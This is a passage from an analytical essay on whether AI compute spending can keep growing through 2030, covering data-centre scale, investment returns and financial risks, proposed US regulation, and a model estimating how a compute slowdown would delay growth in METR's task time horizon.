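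Planned data centres also suggest somewhat slower growth. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The record is scheduled to rise from 1.1 million H100-equivalents at xAI's Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028, doubling about every ten months, though developers may still announce larger sites. If Hyperion ran at a third of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers for 8.6 months, it could do about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ in the same time would take seven Hyperions, or fewer with 8-bit numbers.

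The study deliberately left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Its 2025 successor, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, still forecast that growth would continue through 2030, but listed a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

### Will the spending pay off?

Suppose the four largest spenders' $730 billion for 2026 buys equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a 10 percent return. The equipment then has to earn about $193 billion a year after electricity and staff costs. If the companies invest the same amount every year, the required earnings reach about $963 billion a year by the fifth year.

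Direct revenue from AI is still far below that. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. The comparison with direct AI revenue is incomplete, because Google and Meta also use their chips for search and advertising, and cloud companies sell computing to thousands of other customers.

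The case for investing depends on demand. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in Alphabet's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, July 2026) found that the cloud companies were starting to see returns, though spending was reducing their free cash flow. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic's customers had already run into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

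The same article explains why high demand does not make the investment safe. Developers often have to buy computing before they know how many customers they will have, so they risk either losing customers to rivals or paying for idle machines. A shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of demand in 2028, when many of the sites now under construction will open. Chipmakers have repeatedly had this problem with fabs.

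The investment is also large by historical standards. In *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, Peck (2026) puts it at 3.6 percent of GDP a year, more than railways, canals, highways or electrification took. Epoch AI puts American investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, which is still double the earlier share. The two figures must cover different spending.

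In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a customer that then buys its chips. If that customer fails, the chipmaker loses both a sale and an investment, so trouble at one company spreads more easily to others.

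Share prices had already fallen. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on 5 November, which left it about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money, but S&P's five-year total for the companies' expected spending had risen from $5.3 trillion in August to $5.8 trillion by early December.

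The case for continued investment seems strong for the next year or two, because customers are waiting and much of the construction is under way. The case for investment to keep growing at the 2026 rate until 2030 is much weaker, because AI revenue would have to rise by far more than anyone has yet shown. The large cloud companies could survive a mistake more easily than the AI developers and smaller firms that depend on new funding.

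Governments could also slow the growth, but the relevant measures in the United States are only proposals. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development, Reason reported in November.

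### What slower growth would do to AI capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can complete, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods. Methods improve through experiments, which also need compute, so slower growth in compute holds back both the size of training runs and the search for better methods. Once the growth rates settle down, the model gives:

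growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *m*) × growth of compute

All growth rates here are logarithmic. *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent, which they estimated at 0.45. *m* is the percentage by which methods improve in the long run when compute for experiments rises by 1 percent, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI was 0.95. Together, these values make the time horizon's growth rate about 0.9 times that of compute, so if compute's growth rate halves, the time horizon's does too.

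Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. They assumed growth would stay at the 2029 to 2030 forecast rate after 2030. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend predicts. More demanding targets are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

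If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only 1.49-fold a year and, by a rough estimate from the same formula, the time horizon would double about every two years. Going from tasks that take a day to tasks that take a month of working time requires 4.4 doublings, which would take almost nine years instead of about two and a half.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share methods, so they differ mainly in compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, but the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delays are longer, rising from two years to seven for week-long tasks. Most of the time horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and two families are little evidence for a forecast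 that reaches into the 2030s.

The model's most disputable assumption is that compute for experiments limits research and labour does not. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, because OpenAI's staff had been growing by only about 60 percent a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts progress by 45 percent instead of 50. But AI systems that do research could increase the supply of labour much faster than hiring does, and the assumption excludes that possibility.

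METR found that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled without a matching rise in the growth of training compute. This is a problem for the model if AI labour caused the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute for research explains much of it, the finding fits the model fairly well, because the model counts compute used for experiments as well as training. In that case, a company whose computing budget stopped growing would soon lose much of the acceleration.
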